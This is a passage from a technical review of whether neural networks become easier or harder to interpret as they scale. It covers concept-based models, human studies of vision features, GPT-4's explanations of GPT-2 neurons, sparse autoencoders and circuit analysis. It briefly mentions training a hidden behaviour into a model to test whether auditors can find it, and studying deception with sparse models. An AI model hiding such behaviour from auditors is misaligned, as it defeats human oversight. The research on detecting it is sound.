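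In a company study, volunteers saw only the words most typical of a concept and rated how well various names fitted them. The library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other volunteers and 2.72 for the names of similar but wrong concepts. These ratings support the library's labels, though this part of the study covered only 34 concepts. They do not show that the model uses each concept as its label suggests. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a direction labelled "sports" could also carry hidden information about gender. The label would then be incomplete, even though the direction's contribution to the score would still be exact.

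The exact decomposition is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Since the residual is defined as whatever remains, the three parts would add up just as exactly if the concepts were meaningless. What matters is how much of the score comes from concepts that people understand, and concept contribution doesn't measure that, because it counts discovered concepts as well as known ones. Two invented predictions show the difference:

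| | Known | Discovered | Residual | Concept contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prediction | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 90% |
| Second prediction | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 90% |

Someone reading the labels would understand most of the first prediction but only a tenth of the second. Researchers would have to interpret the discovered concepts after training, much as they do with the entries of a sparse autoencoder. To save memory, the design also confines the roughly 100,000 discovered directions to 256 dimensions, so they must overlap. This overlap is superposition, although the researchers say that giving each concept its own direction avoids it.

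The researchers kept the residual because removing it reduced capability too much. Without it, concept contribution would be 100 per cent by definition. In Steerling-8B, about 12 per cent of the score still comes from the residual.

Concept loss is also hard to interpret, because it averages the error over all 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given passage. In one test, the company's labelling model assigned about eight concepts to a passage. If eight are present, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would score about 0.0022. Steerling-8B's score, rounded to 0.002, is therefore weak evidence of how well the model detects concepts.

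The module also explains only the final step. The transformer layers that produce h are as opaque as in any other model, and Madsen and colleagues do not claim otherwise. An auditor might learn that the concept "bank transfers" raised a word's score without learning why the model brought up bank transfers.

Attempts to control the model give a more practical test. If the model really uses a concept's direction, adding more of that direction should make the model write about the concept. After the main training run, this worked unreliably. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers pushed them, and text quality fell. On a score out of 2 that combined the presence of the concept with the quality of the text, this method reached 1.02, while an ordinary written instruction reached 1.16. The researchers then trained the model specifically to respond to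 such changes, which raised the method's score to 1.15. This fits their view that developers get the properties they train for, but it also means that good scores on the four measures did not guarantee control, which needed separate training.

A stronger test would use goals the company did not choose. For example, outside researchers could train a hidden behaviour into one of the models and see whether auditors find it faster with the concept scores than without them.

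### Whether these designs can reach frontier size

Weight-sparse models are hard to scale because they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same capability. Better software might reduce the gap, but Gao and colleagues think weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match frontier models.

They suggest using sparse models to study ordinary ones instead. In an early experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary four-layer model, with "bridges" that translate activity between the two at each layer. They changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to the one for a single mark, then used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to write a single mark. The effect was weaker in a second task. For frontier models, they propose training bridged sparse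 models only for narrow but important behaviours such as deception. That would take less compute but leave the rest of the frontier model unexplained.

Guide Labs' design adds far less overhead. The concept module makes up about 4 per cent of Steerling-8B's parameters and would make up less than 1 per cent of a frontier model's. The researchers found that small models trained with the module were modestly worse at prediction than those trained on the same data without it, and that the gap did not grow with computation.

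The comparison with other companies' models is less conclusive. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 per cent on seven standard tests, while six open models of similar size, all several generations behind the current frontier, averaged about 58. Those models used two to 16 times as much computation, so the gap may have little to do with interpretability. After further training to follow instructions, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6 per cent on a different set of tests, about 12 points behind five of the same models.

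The fixed library may become a bigger problem than the computation. It contains concepts people already have, so anything unfamiliar that a stronger model learns has to go into the discovered concepts or the residual. If Olah is right about alien concepts, the share from known concepts could shrink even while the total concept contribution stayed near 90 per cent. Gao and colleagues raise a related worry about their own approach, that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that can't be described simply. Developers could still train such a model for simplicity, but it would lose some of the abilities they built it for.

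## Are the features of larger vision models easier for people to understand?

On Olah's curve, interpretability rises from the valley to a peak at about human level, so stronger networks in that range should have clearer features. His main evidence was his own impression that InceptionV1 was easier to understand than AlexNet. Researchers have since tested the idea more carefully with volunteers.

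### Choosing between two photographs

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) was the first large test of this kind. It compared nine models, from InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some models differed mainly in their training data. For example, one version of ResNet-50 was trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and another on 400 million captioned images.

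The researchers picked 84 neurons at random from each model. For each neuron, a participant saw nine photographs that activated it very strongly, nine that activated it very weakly, and two new photographs, one of each kind. The participant had to say which new photograph activated the neuron strongly, so a random guess would be right half the time. About 30 people judged each neuron. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses and kept the 76,000 that passed all their quality checks.

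Participants chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time, with little difference between models, and no model was clearer than InceptionV1. Clarity did not increase with the number of parameters, the number of training images or accuracy on ImageNet, which ranged from about 60 to 85 per cent. In another version of the test, participants saw synthetic images designed to activate the neuron instead of example photographs. They did worse, and their scores tended to fall as the models became more accurate.

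Zimmermann and colleagues designed the study to detect differences of at least ten percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller benefit of model size. The 80 per cent also overstates how well people understood the neurons, because the new photographs were extreme cases. When they used slightly less extreme photographs for two of the models, scores dropped sharply. People could often recognise what activated a neuron most, but they understood much less about how it responded to other photographs.

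### The same test on 835 models

Testing every neuron in hundreds of models this way would cost more than a billion dollars. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) therefore replaced the participants with a program that compares images using a similarity measure fitted to human judgments. Suppose one new photograph has an average similarity of 0.50 to the strongly activating examples and 0.30 to the weakly activating ones, while the other has similarities of 0.40 and 0.35. The differences are 0.20 and 0.05, so the program favours the first photograph. The further apart these differences are, the higher the probability it gives to that choice. A neuron's score is the average probability the program gives to the right answer.

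The program's scores correlated at 0.80 with people's scores for the same neurons, close to the maximum of 0.82 that the researchers estimated was possible given the noise in the human scores. The researchers also used the program to predict which neurons would be easy or hard to understand, and tests with new participants confirmed the predictions.

Zimmermann and colleagues then scored the clarity of more than 70 million neurons in 835 models. InceptionV1 had the highest average score. The averages ranged only from 0.80 to 0.91, but more accurate models tended to score lower (correlation −0.54). The clearest neurons were about equally clear in every model, and most of the difference between models came from neurons that were close to unreadable. Neurons also tended to be clearer in a network's wider layers. This would be expected if superposition makes neurons harder to understand, but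 wider layers may also differ in other ways.

The researchers also followed one ResNet-50 through 100 passes over its training data. Its clarity jumped to about 0.93 during the first pass, then declined while its accuracy kept rising. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, which are useful because, for example, a lot of blue makes a fish more likely, and later replaces them with more complex ones. The decline happened with a fixed number of parameters, and it runs opposite to Olah's curve, which predicts that clarity rises with capability during the climb out of the valley. But the clarity score does not measure whether a neuron is useful. Even before training, with random parameters, the network scored above chance, apparently because many neurons responded to colour.

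*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) reports results more favourable to scale. They used automated measures of clarity, checked against the judgments of more than 218 people. ResNet-18, a narrow network, had more neurons with several meanings than wider networks did, and a ResNet-50 with more extensive training had clearer neurons than the standard version. Clarity also depended on design, as vision transformers were less clear than ResNets.

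The studies may conflict partly because they measured different layers. Dreyer and colleagues scored only the last layer before the output, while the other two studies averaged over many layers. In the 2023 study, the two models trained on 400 million captioned images had neurons that were easier to understand in their later layers than in their earlier ones. Zimmermann and colleagues suggested that large datasets might make later layers easier to understand but earlier ones harder. Averaging over the whole network would hide such an improvement in the later layers.

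### Solving the task by elimination

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in the choice task. Participants can give the right answer because they have learned what a neuron doesn't respond to. If the weakly activating examples show corn and one of the two new photographs does too, participants can choose the other without knowing what the neuron detects.

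To see how much this mattered, the researchers replaced the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of each neuron's range, which give almost no information about the neuron. Participants should then have been right only half the time, but they did better, by different amounts for the two models tested, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
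|---|---|---|
| Correct with informative examples | 83% | 80% |
| Correct with uninformative examples | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Improvement | 23.0 points | 26.4 points |
| Improvement as a share of the maximum possible | 57.5% | 56.9% |

Colin and colleagues compare the improvements in points, which puts ViT-B/32 ahead and reverses the original order. But participants could improve by at most 40 points on ResNet-50 and 46.4 on ViT-B/32. As a share of the possible improvement, the two models are level. The share is the better comparison if participants solve some trials by elimination and a certain proportion of the rest by understanding the neuron. So the control experiment removes ResNet-50's lead, but it doesn't show that ViT-B/32 is easier to understand.

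The ranking of 835 models has the same weakness. The program also compares each new photograph with the weakly activating examples, so it can succeed by elimination. It probably does so more often for some models than for others, which makes small differences between models hard to trust, including some that contribute to the correlation with accuracy.

### Pointing and describing

For their main experiment, Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that participants could not solve by eliminating a wrong answer. They tested six vision transformers. ViT-S and ViT-B learned to classify photographs from labeled examples. The other four are foundation models, which developers train for general use and then adapt to particular tasks. CLIP and SigLIP learned to match images with text, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images without labels.

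The researchers tested sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons, because polysemantic neurons could have distorted the comparison. For each of 559 photographs, they found the three features that contributed most to each model's classification. They could therefore compare features that did similar work in different models, but only in each model's final layers.

Participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated a feature, heatmaps showing where it was active in each photograph, and a synthetic image. In one task, they clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. In the other, they wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed the quality checks.

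The pointing score depends on how active the feature was where the participant clicked. The most active point in the image scores 100, the least active 0, and a point of average activity 50. Suppose activity is below average in 80 per cent of the image. A click on a point more active than 95 per cent of the image is then three-quarters of the way from the 80th percentile to the 100th, so it scores 87.5. The researchers treat 50 as chance, but random clicks on this image would average only 35. Random clicks score lower when a feature is active in a small area, so high scores on such features are more impressive.

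The researchers scored the descriptions on fit and agreement. Fit is how similar a description is, measured with CLIP, to the parts of the photographs that activated the feature. Descriptions paired with images from a different feature had an average fit of 0.19. Agreement is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were.

| Model | Learned from | Pointing | Fit | Agreement | Confidence |
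|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |

ViT-B did better than all four foundation models on pointing, fit and agreement. Participants felt most confident about DINOv2, which other researchers had treated as a reference for interpretable features. But they pointed to its features least accurately and agreed least about what they were, and only the descriptions of SigLIP's features fitted worse. People's confidence that they understand a feature is evidently a poor guide to whether they do. This is a reason to be cautious about Olah's impressions too, though he had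 studied his networks for far longer.

Some of these results are more robust than others. ViT-B kept its lead in fit when six other models replaced CLIP as the judge. When the researchers trained a second sparse autoencoder for each model, only about half of the features they had found in CLIP and DINOv3 reappeared. However, excluding the features that did not reappear changed no model's pointing score by more than 3.3 points.

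The pointing scores were more sensitive to the choice of heatmap. When the researchers scored the same clicks against heatmaps made by another method, ViT-B got 73.8, DINOv3 72.4 and CLIP 72.2. ViT-B's lead shrank from more than six points to less than two, and ViT-S, at 69.2, fell behind DINOv3 and CLIP. DINOv2 and SigLIP were still well below the rest. The pointing task is therefore good evidence that DINOv2 and SigLIP are less clear than ViT-B, but weak evidence about foundation models in general.

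Clarity also depends on how researchers present a feature. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a small blinded test in which four people and two AI models rated synthetic images for 100 features. They found the images from a new method clearer than those from MACO, the method that Colin and colleagues had used. Both methods depicted the same features, so a low score can be partly due to the image rather than the feature. Participants in Colin and colleagues' larger experiment also saw real photographs, which should have reduced this problem.

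### Size, training and capability

Five of the six models are about the same size, so the experiment mainly compares kinds of training. Only ViT-S and ViT-B can be used to compare sizes. ViT-B has roughly four times as many parameters as ViT-S, and participants were 5.7 points better at pointing to its features. They also agreed slightly more about what those features were, but their descriptions didn't fit the features any better.

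This result favours the larger model, as Olah's curve would predict, but it compares only one pair of models. The sparse autoencoder for ViT-B also had twice as many dictionary entries, 7,680 against 3,840, which may have produced more specific features. Colin and colleagues say it is an open question whether the gap between the labelled and foundation models would persist at larger sizes.

They also conclude that clarity is largely unrelated to capability, because it had no significant correlation with how well the models classified images, labelled the regions of an image or worked out which regions belong to the same object. That conclusion is too strong for a study of six models, where a correlation has to reach about ±0.81 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. All six correlations for classification and region labelling were negative, from −0.48 to −0.77. The strongest, between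 region labelling and the fit of the descriptions, would be a strong relationship if it held up in more models. These results fit a substantial trade-off between clarity and capability at least as well as they fit no relationship.

Neither of the human studies included AlexNet, so Olah's original comparison is still untested. The studies are evidence, though, against the expectation that clarity keeps rising in models more accurate than InceptionV1. The curve could still be right if InceptionV1 is at its peak, but then most vision models developed since would already be in the part where clarity declines.

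### What the clearer models have in common

The property that best predicted a model's clarity was locality, the degree to which a feature's activity is concentrated in a small part of the image. For a heatmap with activity x₁, x₂, …, xₙ at its n pixels, Colin and colleagues measured it as

H = (√n − (x₁ + … + xₙ) / √(x₁² + … + xₙ²)) / (√n − 1).

H is 1 if all the activity is in one pixel and 0 if it is the same everywhere. In a four-pixel image, activity of (1, 1, 0, 0) gives an H of 0.59. Across the six models, locality correlated with pointing (0.91), fit (0.99) and agreement (0.82), probably because a feature active only on a wheel gives people something definite to name. If the feature is also active on the road and the sky, they have to guess what the three have in common.

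In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues tested a similar idea, that neurons are clearer when their activity stands out locally, and found only weak correlations (−0.24 to 0.14). But they compared individual neurons in convolutional networks, and their participants didn't need to know where in a photograph a neuron was active. Locality may therefore matter only for some tasks or network designs. It could also reflect some other difference between the six transformers.

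The clearer models also tended to sort things into broad categories much as people do, for example in whether a buffalo is more similar to a spider than to grass. On one set of human judgments, this agreement correlated at about 0.85 with all three measures of clarity. On another set, the correlations were 0.6 to 0.71, which is not statistically significant with six models. Agreement on finer distinctions, such as how alike two species of butterfly are, showed no consistent relationship with clarity.

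However, the researchers report 33 correlations between clarity and other properties, and with so many, a few would probably look significant by chance. Only the correlation between locality and fit would remain significant after a strict correction for this. The result about broad categories is worth following up but isn't established.

DINOv3 offers some hope that developers could make features clearer without giving up capability. Its training explicitly encourages local features, and it is among the most capable of the six models. Participants scored 8.6 points higher when pointing to its features than when pointing to DINOv2's. But their descriptions fitted hardly any better (0.260 compared with 0.259), and the two models differ in other ways. A proper test would be to train the same model with and without the part of the objective that encourages locality.

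Dreyer and colleagues ran an experiment of this type with a different objective. They penalised activity during training so that fewer neurons were active at once. The neurons became clearer, had fewer mixed meanings and duplicated one another less. This supports the view that training strongly influences clarity, at least in the layer they measured.

### Whether the unclear features are superhuman

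Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models match or exceed people on many tests partly because they develop "superhuman" features, which are effective but hard for people to understand. If so, these features are Olah's alien abstractions, and they appeared in models that are small by current standards.

A simpler explanation is that these features are diffuse. People will struggle to describe a feature that responds to a dog together with the grass and the fence around it, even if they are capable of understanding it. The researchers found that foundation models tend to have features of this kind. ViT-S and ViT-B also had an advantage because they learned from labels that people chose, which would push their features towards things that have names. Features that develop without this pressure may be unfamiliar to people, but that doesn't make them superior.

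The suggestion is also hard to reconcile with the claim that clarity and capability are unrelated. If these models were so capable because of features that people can't understand, less clear models should generally perform better. The correlations are negative, which hints at this pattern, but the researchers interpret them as showing no relationship.

The participants also had little chance to learn, since they finished the whole experiment in 10 to 13 minutes, and they weren't chosen for expertise. A birdwatcher might recognise a feature that responds to the wing markings of one species of finch, where most people would write "small bird". A low score could mean that a feature is alien, muddled or just unfamiliar to the person looking at it.

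## Does the understanding of language models keep up with their size?

Language models have grown far more than vision models, and researchers have changed their methods as the models grew. They began by explaining single neurons, moved on to the features in sparse autoencoders, and now trace how those features combine into circuits. Few studies apply the same method to both small and large models of one design, so there is little evidence on whether larger models are harder to understand. Most of the evidence is about whether a method still works on a large model.

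### One model explains another's neurons

Even an old language model has too many neurons for people to inspect one at a time. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), therefore used a stronger model, GPT-4, to try to explain all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

GPT-4 first looked at the texts that activated a neuron most strongly, with the activation marked at each token, and wrote a short explanation. A simulator, also GPT-4, then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activation at each token of some test texts. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Suppose GPT-4 explains a neuron as responding to days of the week, when it also responds to months:

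| Token | closed | every | Tuesday | in | March |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.79, even though the explanation misses one of the two things that activate the neuron.

The researchers also used a stricter score, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in their class notes, *Automated Interpretability*. To compute it, the researchers replaced the model's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how much its output changed. This took a lot of computation, so they mostly relied on the correlation, which seemed a reasonable substitute.

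Most explanations scored poorly. OpenAI found over 1,000 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8, well under 1 per cent of the total. Most of these neurons were not very interesting, and GPT-4 failed to explain many other neurons that were interesting.

The scores also fell as the explained model got larger. Atkinson and Feucht write that the scores "plummet", while varying the capability of the explainer, the role GPT-4 played, changed them only slowly. OpenAI had hoped its method would keep pace with AI because better models would write better explanations. On these trends, the explained models were getting harder to explain faster than the explainers were improving.

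This evidence about clarity doesn't show why clarity fell. OpenAI suggested that later layers are harder to explain, and larger models usually have more layers. A neuron may also have too many meanings for a short explanation, or represent a single concept that people have no word for. Elhage and colleagues had found little change with size when people judged neurons in Anthropic's models, but they only had to recognise what a neuron's strongest activations had in common, which is easier than predicting its activity token by token.

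Another of OpenAI's experiments suggests that neurons were a poor choice of unit. The researchers searched one layer for directions, or patterns of activity across neurons, that GPT-4 could explain well. The average score was 0.718 for these directions and 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The comparison favours the directions because the search selected them for high scores, and they may not play an important role in the model. Still, GPT-4 could explain some patterns much better than it could explain the neurons themselves.

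### An audit of the best explanations

A high score was weak evidence that an explanation was right. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited 300 of the explanations that had scored at least 0.8. They wrote sentences containing words that each explanation covered, and collected words that actually activated the neuron.

On average, 64 per cent of the words covered by an explanation activated its neuron, and the explanation covered 50 per cent of the words that activated the neuron. One neuron, supposedly for days of the week, responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another, and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia. Even among these 300 explanations, those with higher GPT-4 scores did not do better in the audit.

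The scoring method missed these errors because it tested each explanation on only ten texts, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000" but is explained as responding to "the years 2000 and 2001". Only a text containing "2001" can expose the mistake. If one text in 1,000 contains it, five random texts will include such a text only about 0.5 per cent of the time, so the explanation will nearly always get a perfect score.

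They also tested whether the model used each neuron as its explanation suggested. For example, if a neuron represents years, the model should use it to complete "The year after 2023 is". The researchers replaced the neuron's activation with its value from a sentence about a different year and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. They found little or no effect across the neurons they tested.

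GPT-2 XL may still have a concept of a year, spread over many neurons. The researchers tried detecting each concept from 16 neurons at once, using a simple formula fitted to the data. Neurons with relevant explanations scored 0.73 on a measure that accounts for both false positives and false negatives, but 16 random neurons scored 0.69. Since the researchers could detect the concepts almost anywhere they looked, naming one neuron after a concept did little to show where the model stored it.

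### Features in a much larger model

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for concepts in directions across many neurons. The method had worked on a one-layer language model, but it was unclear whether it would work on large commercial models. Templeton and colleagues tested this on Claude 3 Sonnet by training sparse autoencoders with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries on the activity halfway through the model.

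The researchers compared 100 random features from the smallest dictionary with 100 random neurons. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, wrote an explanation of each and used it to predict activity on new text. Its predictions were significantly more accurate for the features, on average. Most features also did not duplicate a neuron. For 82 per cent of those checked, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature's activity.

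Some features represented abstract ideas. One was active when code contained a misspelled variable, a division by zero or an invalid input, but not when ordinary English contained the same misspelling. The researchers changed the feature's strength to test whether the model used it. When they strongly activated it on correct code, the model predicted an error message. When they suppressed it on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the fault. The audit had found no such causal evidence for neurons.

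A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was active on descriptions of the bridge in several languages and on photographs of it, although the researchers had trained the dictionary only on text. Examples like this show that features in a large model can be very clear, but not that features get clearer with size. The researchers did not apply the same test to smaller versions of the model, and they chose the examples for being easy to interpret.

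OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4 was less encouraging. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary with 16 million entries on 40 billion tokens. A large fraction of random examples of a feature's activity still did not fit a single meaning, especially in GPT-4. The researchers thought larger dictionaries and more training data might solve this. If so, the features were unclear because the dictionary was inadequate, and GPT-4's own concepts may be clearer than they appeared.

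However, larger dictionaries make clarity harder to measure, because their features are more specific and explanations that are too broad become a more serious problem. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word stop" got a high score although it also covered many cases where the feature was inactive.

### Clearer with training, then slightly less so

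Training length, like model size, affects how clear a model's representations are. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 tiny transformers, each with about 142,000 parameters, for much longer than usual. They learned to predict sequences from a process that moves between three hidden states. The ideal way to predict the next symbol is to work out how likely each state is, so the researcher knew in advance what a clear representation would look like.

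The networks' activity matched these probabilities more and more closely over 10 million training steps, and their predictions improved. But when one network trained for 100 million steps, the match eventually got somewhat worse and began to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network passed close to the ideal representation while heading toward a slightly different one, because a network of its size can't express the exact probabilities.

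The pattern resembles the end of Olah's curve, but the cause is nearly the opposite. The network moved away from the concept a person would look for because it was too small to represent that concept perfectly, not because it had found a better one. The result comes from only one long run on an artificial task, and the experiment didn't vary the number of parameters.

### Larger models need larger dictionaries

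The best evidence about model size itself concerns coverage and effort. Gao and colleagues also trained dictionaries, each allowed 32 entries per token, on a series of smaller models that shared GPT-4's design and training set-up. Larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, and adding entries reduced the error more slowly.

If this trend continues, the work needed for a given level of coverage will grow with the model, even if every feature is easy to understand. The test may be somewhat unfair to larger models, though, because they may have more features active at once, and a fixed limit of 32 would then leave more of them out.

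For GPT-4, the researchers fitted a formula to the error that remains when a dictionary has n entries and may use k of them per token:

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k · ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

An error of 1 means that the dictionary does no better than always guessing the average activity. The first part of the formula shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the second part doesn't depend on n. Putting numbers into the formula shows how much this matters:

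| Entries in the dictionary | Error with 32 entries per token | Error with 128 entries per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 36% | 28% |
| 16 million | 30% | 23% |
| No limit | 20% | 18% |

A dictionary 16 times as large reduces the error by only about five or six percentage points. On this fit, close to a fifth of the variation would remain unexplained no matter how many entries the researchers added. The last row is an extrapolation far beyond the dictionaries they trained.

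Gao and colleagues mention that the remainder may be partly noise and may also contain structure that a sum of a few directions can't express. Nobody needs to understand noise, so if that is all that remains, the dictionary is closer to complete than it appears in the table. But larger dictionaries of this kind will never capture such structure if it exists.

### What the missing part costs

To test how much the missing part affects GPT-4's performance, Gao and colleagues replaced the model's activity at one layer with the reconstruction from the dictionary of 16 million entries, then ran the remaining layers on it. By one common measure, the reconstruction recovered 98.2 per cent of the performance that GPT-4 lost when they set the layer's activity to zero.

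But that comparison is very generous, because zeroing the activity wrecks the model, so even a poor reconstruction looks good beside it. The researchers therefore worked out how much computation it would take to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 did with the reconstruction. It would take about 10 per cent of the computation used to train GPT-4, so the part that the dictionary missed accounted for the improvement from the other 90 per cent.

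That is still an estimate of what the features capture, whether or not anyone understands them. Gao and colleagues also tried to measure how well a model works when its features are replaced by explanations of them, using GPT-2 small, which has a little over 100 million parameters. For each feature, a program found the shortest phrases that activated it and recorded them as patterns, with blanks where any word would do. The researchers then used the patterns to predict each feature's activity, rebuilt the layer from those predictions, and ran the rest of the model.

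The result predicted text better than a method based only on which word tends to follow which, and larger dictionaries improved the predictions. That method is a weak baseline, but the test is one of the few that measure both the clarity and the coverage of explanations, since vague explanations and missing features both make the predictions worse. The patterns were crude, and explanations in full sentences might do much better, but the researchers thought testing them this way would take too many resources.

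### Concepts that have no feature

Templeton and colleagues also measured coverage by starting with concepts that the model could clearly describe and searching for features that represented them. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found in their largest dictionary features for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs.

Whether a concept had a feature depended mainly on how often it appeared in the training text. The researchers checked between 100 and 200 names each for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Common names almost always had a feature, and rare ones usually didn't. Larger dictionaries had features for rarer names, but about 65 per cent of the entries in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million working features.

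This led to a rough rule that a dictionary with N working features has about an even chance of including a concept that appears once in every N tokens. The dictionary with 12 million working features therefore included concepts that appear about once in 12 million tokens. Including one that appears once in a billion tokens would take around a billion working features.

That is more than 80 times as many as they had. They also expected to need data in proportion to the number of features. If so, 80 times as many features would take about 6,400 times as much computation, because computation grows with the number of features multiplied by the amount of data. They thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, and that finding them in every layer would take much more computation than training the model had. They called this untenable and said the field needed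 more efficient methods.

A dictionary can represent a concept without having a separate feature for it. For example, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state could together identify New York City. But someone searching the dictionary's labels for New York City would find nothing. This matters most for an auditor, who may be looking for something that appears very rarely in ordinary text.

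Features may also become harder to isolate as models get deeper. Templeton and colleagues think large models spread many features across several layers, and suspect that this gets worse with scale. A dictionary built for one layer can then capture only the part of a feature that has formed by that layer.

### A circuit in Chinchilla

Even a complete list of features would not show how a model uses them. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz et al., 2023) tests whether the methods for finding circuits in small models work on the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. AI Frontiers cites this DeepMind project as a warning.

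Researchers studied how Chinchilla, once it has identified the right answer to a multiple-choice question, finds and outputs the letter next to it. This step is simple for a person, but smaller models in the same family, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, chose the right letter only 25 and 26 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. Chinchilla chose it 68 per cent of the time. The researchers could study an ability that only the large model had, but they couldn't compare its circuit with one in a smaller model.

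Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads and 80 blocks of neurons. The researchers measured how much each of these 5,200 components directly raised the score of the correct letter. Forty-five of them, less than 1 per cent, accounted for 80 per cent of the total positive effect. To check this, they recorded the activity of all 45 on a question whose answer was, for example, C and inserted it while the model was answering a question whose answer was A. The model then mostly answered C.

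Lieberum and colleagues used existing methods to find the end of the circuit in a model hundreds of times larger than those in earlier studies, but explaining what its parts did was harder. The most interesting heads attended from the end of the question to the letter of the correct answer. The researchers found that three dimensions were enough to describe how these heads selected a letter, and guessed that the dimensions represented an item's position in a list.

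They tested this by changing the questions. Removing the introduction or separating the answers with semicolons made no significant difference. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, the three dimensions accounted for only a third to a half of the usual effect. The heads seemed to combine a general representation of "second item" with information specific to the letter B.

In Olah's comparison with software, the researchers had recovered the program's outline but could not name one of its variables exactly. They wrote a short program to describe what the heads do, and warned that its variable names were only approximately right. The inaccuracy could matter for an unusual question, such as one with the labels 1, 2, C and D.

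The search worked at 70 billion parameters, and the relevant part of the model was small, but the account of that part was incomplete. It covered only the last step of one task, on six subjects where Chinchilla performed well, and did not explain how the model determined which answers were correct.

### Features shared between languages

Later work at Anthropic combined circuits with dictionaries. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the blocks of neurons in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a dictionary whose features could each contribute to several later layers. This addressed the problem of features spread across layers. For a single prompt, they could then graph which features influenced which others on the way to the answer.

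The method gave the researchers satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose those prompts themselves, and each graph described only part of what the model did with one prompt, so the figure doesn't mean that they understood a quarter of the model.

Some of the results suggest that size can make a model's concepts clearer. When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, many of the same features were active in all three languages, while separate features determined the language of the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared a larger proportion of its features between languages than a smaller model did, and the difference was especially large for languages with different scripts.

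This fits the guess in the forum debate about Olah's curve that GPT-2 was too small to treat "cheese" and "fromage" as the same concept. Shared features also save effort, since someone who understands one doesn't need to study it again in each language. But the comparison involved only two models, which may have differed in more than size. And the circuits that connect clear features can still be complicated. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) cites the same research for the finding that circuits in larger models are denser and harder to isolate.

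### Attention design as a rival to size

Venkatesh argues that the design of a model's attention heads affects its circuits more than its size does. An attention head compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier one, then copies a "value" from the tokens that match best. In the standard design, every head has its own keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory.

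The study compared three models of each kind. Pythia models use the standard design, while Qwen2.5 models use grouped-query attention. There were three tasks:

- **Names.** Given "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to", the model should continue with "Mary".
- **Repetition.** When part of a random sequence appears for the second time, the model should continue it as before.
- **Facts.** The model should complete statements such as "The capital of France is".

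For each task, the researcher disabled heads one at a time, starting with the most important, until performance had fallen by 80 per cent. A small number of disabled heads means the model's ability depends on only a few.

| Model | Parameters | Names | Repetition | Facts that all models in the family knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 160 million | 5 | Could not do the task | 135 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 2 | 22 | 50 |
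| Pythia | 6.9 billion | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 1 | 6 | 1 |
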